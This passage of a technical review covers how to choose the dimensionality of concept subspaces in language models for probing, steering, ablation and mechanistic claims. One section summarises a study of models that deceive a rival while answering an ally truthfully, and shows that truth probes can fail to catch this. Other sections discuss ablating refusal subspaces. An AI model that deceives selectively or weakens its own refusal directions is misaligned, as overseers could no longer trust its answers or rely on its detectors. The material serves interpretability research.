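| Concept | Shape | Intrinsic dimension | Flat dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Line | 1 | 1 |
| Days | Circle | 1 | 2 |
| Years | Helix | 1 | 3 |
| Colours | Paraboloid (a bowl-shaped surface) | 2 | 3 |

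More bends raise the number of dimensions counted by explained variance and interchange, but they do not raise the intrinsic dimension. Their effect on probe counts depends on the tolerance, as it did for the constructed circle of days.

### Thresholds and tolerances

Raising a variance threshold or tightening a tolerance never lowers the dimension count. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the first three principal components of sets of steering vectors in Gemma-2B held 79.2, 11.9 and 4.0 percent of the variance on average. With these averages, the ordinary thresholds of 75, 90 and 95 percent give one, two and three dimensions. The first component's share ranged from 63.6 to 88.1 percent across sets, so the 75 percent threshold alone would give different counts for different sets.

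### Sample size

Small samples raise the noise floor, which hides weak directions, and they make the participation ratio and the usual intrinsic-dimension estimates too low. When noise dominates, the number of components kept under a fixed-share rule rises with sample size, because larger samples have more noise components.

With few labels, probe accuracy also tends to peak at a smaller *k*, because each extra dimension lets the probe fit more noise. In Cho and colleagues' GPT-2 results, the standard deviation between data splits grew from 0.003 with one dimension to 0.034 with 32. In Qwen2-7B, accuracy peaked at 12 dimensions for TruthfulQA, 5 for the fact-checking dataset FEVER, 3 for science questions (SciQ) and 2 for CommonsenseQA. TruthfulQA had the most questions, which may partly explain its higher peak. But accuracy peaked at 5 in a separate sweep with the same model and dataset,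 so the exact position of a peak is not very informative.

The number of classes can impose a stricter limit. Yuan and Su found that the concept structure in their subspace levelled off at about eight to ten dimensions, but their 18 class averages can span at most 17. A larger set of reasoning concepts might well need more dimensions.

### Mixed datasets

Combining datasets tends to raise any dimension count that includes directions beyond the first. For example, adding negated statements raised the count for truth. Combining datasets also widened the gap between Vicidomini's first component and the full probe.

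A dataset that is too uniform can cause a more serious problem, which a larger *k* wouldn't solve. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies models that answer an ally truthfully and deceive a rival. In the ally trials, the true answer is always the answer that the model should give, so a probe can't distinguish the two. At the final layer, a truth probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. A probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, but having too few examples wouldn't explain the first probe's reversed ranking.

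### Scores with a ceiling

Saturation counts come out too low when the score can't rise any further. In the video study, steering towards "impossible" changed the classification of 25 percent of the videos, and stronger steering changed no more because the probe had already classified the other 75 percent as impossible. Comparing subspaces of different sizes at that strength would have produced a curve that was flat from the first dimension. The refusal rates for the eleven directions in Gemma-2-9B may have the same problem.

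### Ranks that predict side effects

Researchers can also choose a rank by how well it helps them predict side effects. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) assigns a two-dimensional subspace to each of five categories of refused request, such as requests for pirated or sexual content. Ablating one category's subspace also changed the model's preference for refusing requests in the other categories.

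We might expect larger side effects between categories whose subspaces overlap more. But the raw overlap was high for most pairs because the subspaces shared directions related to the decision to refuse. Sharma and colleagues therefore measured overlap after removing a decision subspace, which consists of the components most correlated with the difference in log-probability between refusing and complying. The table shows the correlation between the remaining overlap and the size of the side effects.

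| Dimensions removed | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.04 |

In Llama, the correlation is strongest when one dimension is removed and disappears when four are removed. Mistral shows a weaker version of the same pattern, and its final value is too close to zero to count as a real reversal. In Gemma, the correlation is weak throughout. Removing too many dimensions probably discards some of the shared structure that causes the side effects.

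A rank of 1 or 2 is therefore a sensible choice for predicting side effects, at least in Llama and Mistral. This doesn't show that the decision to refuse has one or two dimensions, because the ablations were the same in every row of the table and only the measure of overlap differed.

### Detection

To detect a concept, a researcher should choose the *k* with the best held-out accuracy on data that differ from the training data. The directions have to keep working when the topic or context changes, but it doesn't matter whether the model uses them. The best *k* may be much smaller than the full number of dimensions. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on SciQ, AUROC was 0.50 with all 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2-7B and 0.64 with five.

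The test data should also resemble the intended use. In the same model, a five-dimensional detector had an AUROC of 0.957 on prewritten answers to CommonsenseQA but only 0.688 on the model's own answers.

A high score can still come from the wording of the texts. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probes with a floor, the accuracy a classifier can reach from the words alone. For truth probes trained on statements about cities and tested on negated statements about Spanish words, the floor was 0.50. Two published probes reached 0.96 and 0.99, so they can't have relied on wording alone.

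### Removal

Removing a concept requires measuring leakage, the effect of ablation on the model's behaviour, and the damage to other tasks. A researcher who measured only the first two would have no reason to stop adding dimensions.

Sharma and colleagues ablated category subspaces of different ranks in Gemma-2-9B and measured the average change in the model's preference for refusing.

| Rank | Change in the target category | Change in the other categories |
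|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

The effect on the target category saturates at two dimensions, and the third adds only side effects. Rank 2 was chosen as a compromise. But going from one dimension to two roughly doubles the intended effect and triples the side effects, so someone who mainly wants to avoid side effects could reasonably choose rank 1.

### Steering

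Probe accuracy is a poor guide for steering, because the directions that best predict a concept may have little effect on the output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions with the largest effect on later computation. Median accuracy dropped only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent, but the restricted probes steered the model much better than ordinary probes did. Choosing the subspace by accuracy alone would have kept the directions that interfere with steering.

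It is better to plot the strength of the effect, coherence and coverage separately as *k* increases than to rely on a combined score like the one Wang and colleagues use. Coverage matters for concepts with many values, such as animals, and much less for refusal. Steering may also be unnecessary, since Appapogu and colleagues found that no method consistently did better than asking for the concept in the prompt.

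### Description of structure

To describe a concept's shape, a researcher should report both the intrinsic dimension and the linear span. A shape with an intrinsic dimension of 1 could be a straight line or a curve that spans six dimensions, and a shape with a linear span of 2 could be a circle or a filled disc.

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) assumes that the days of the week form a continuous circle and therefore gives them an intrinsic dimension of 1. Gupta and colleagues' results make that assumption doubtful.

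Moving along the fitted shape can help test such assumptions. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fitted a surface with two coordinates to a set of concepts that a model had learned from its prompt. Steering along one coordinate changed the corresponding part of the output and had little effect on the other part. This is better evidence for two dimensions than a nearest-neighbour estimate could provide, because it shows that each coordinate has its own effect on behaviour.

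### Claims about mechanism

Interchange with isolation tests is the most suitable criterion for claims about how a model computes its answer. An interchange intervention succeeds only if the model gives a specific new answer, which is harder to produce by accident than a general loss of accuracy. Isolation tests then set an upper limit on *k*. A swap can still produce the right answer through a route the model doesn't normally use, so the result should also hold for swaps that keep activations within their normal range.

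The choice of swap also matters. When Yuan and Su swapped forms of the same concept, success meant unchanged output. Swaps in random ten-dimensional subspaces preserved about 99 percent of the most likely tokens, more than swaps in the concept subspace did. A high score can therefore be evidence that a swap does little harm, but not that the subspace carries the concept. Swapping two different concepts and checking for the predicted change would be a much better test.

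### A procedure for choosing k

1. Fix the purpose, the score and the tolerance before looking at any results.
2. Estimate the noise floor by running the same analysis on data without the concept, such as differences between arbitrary pairs of texts.
3. Draw the curve of the score against *k* on held-out data, with error bars. If the concept has an open list of values, as speaker identity does, hold out whole values as well as individual examples.
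4. Compare each point on the curve with random subspaces of equal rank, preferably ones that follow the spread of the activations.
5. Repeat the analysis across datasets and layers, and check whether the subspace stays the same as well as its rank.
6. Report a range of values for *k*, along with the tolerance that gives each one.

Step 4 is easy to pass when the comparison is with ordinary random directions. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, the category subspaces had on average 147 to 319 times the effect of ordinary random subspaces, even though ablating the category subspaces was far from selective.

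Step 5 can change the result more than the choice of *k* does. In one model, Cho and colleagues found that AUROC with five dimensions ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 across layers. At the best layer, increasing the dimensions from one to five raised AUROC only from 0.86 to 0.92. The subspace can also be unstable even when its rank is fixed. When Sharma and colleagues re-estimated their two-dimensional subspaces from resampled data, the average overlap was 0.69 in Llama, 0.40 in Gemma and 0.33 in Mistral (1 means identical subspaces). These overlaps are far above chance, but by this measure less than half of the subspace was reproducible in Gemma and Mistral.

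Cho and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B can illustrate the report in step 6. On TruthfulQA, AUROC was 0.860 with one dimension, 0.888 with two and 0.899 with three, and peaked at 0.902. A tolerance of 0.05 below the peak gives one dimension, 0.02 gives two and 0.01 gives three. The standard deviation between data splits was nearly 0.02, so the data don't clearly distinguish two dimensions from three. A fair summary would be "one to three dimensions for tolerances from 0.05 to 0.01", along with the layer, token position and dataset.
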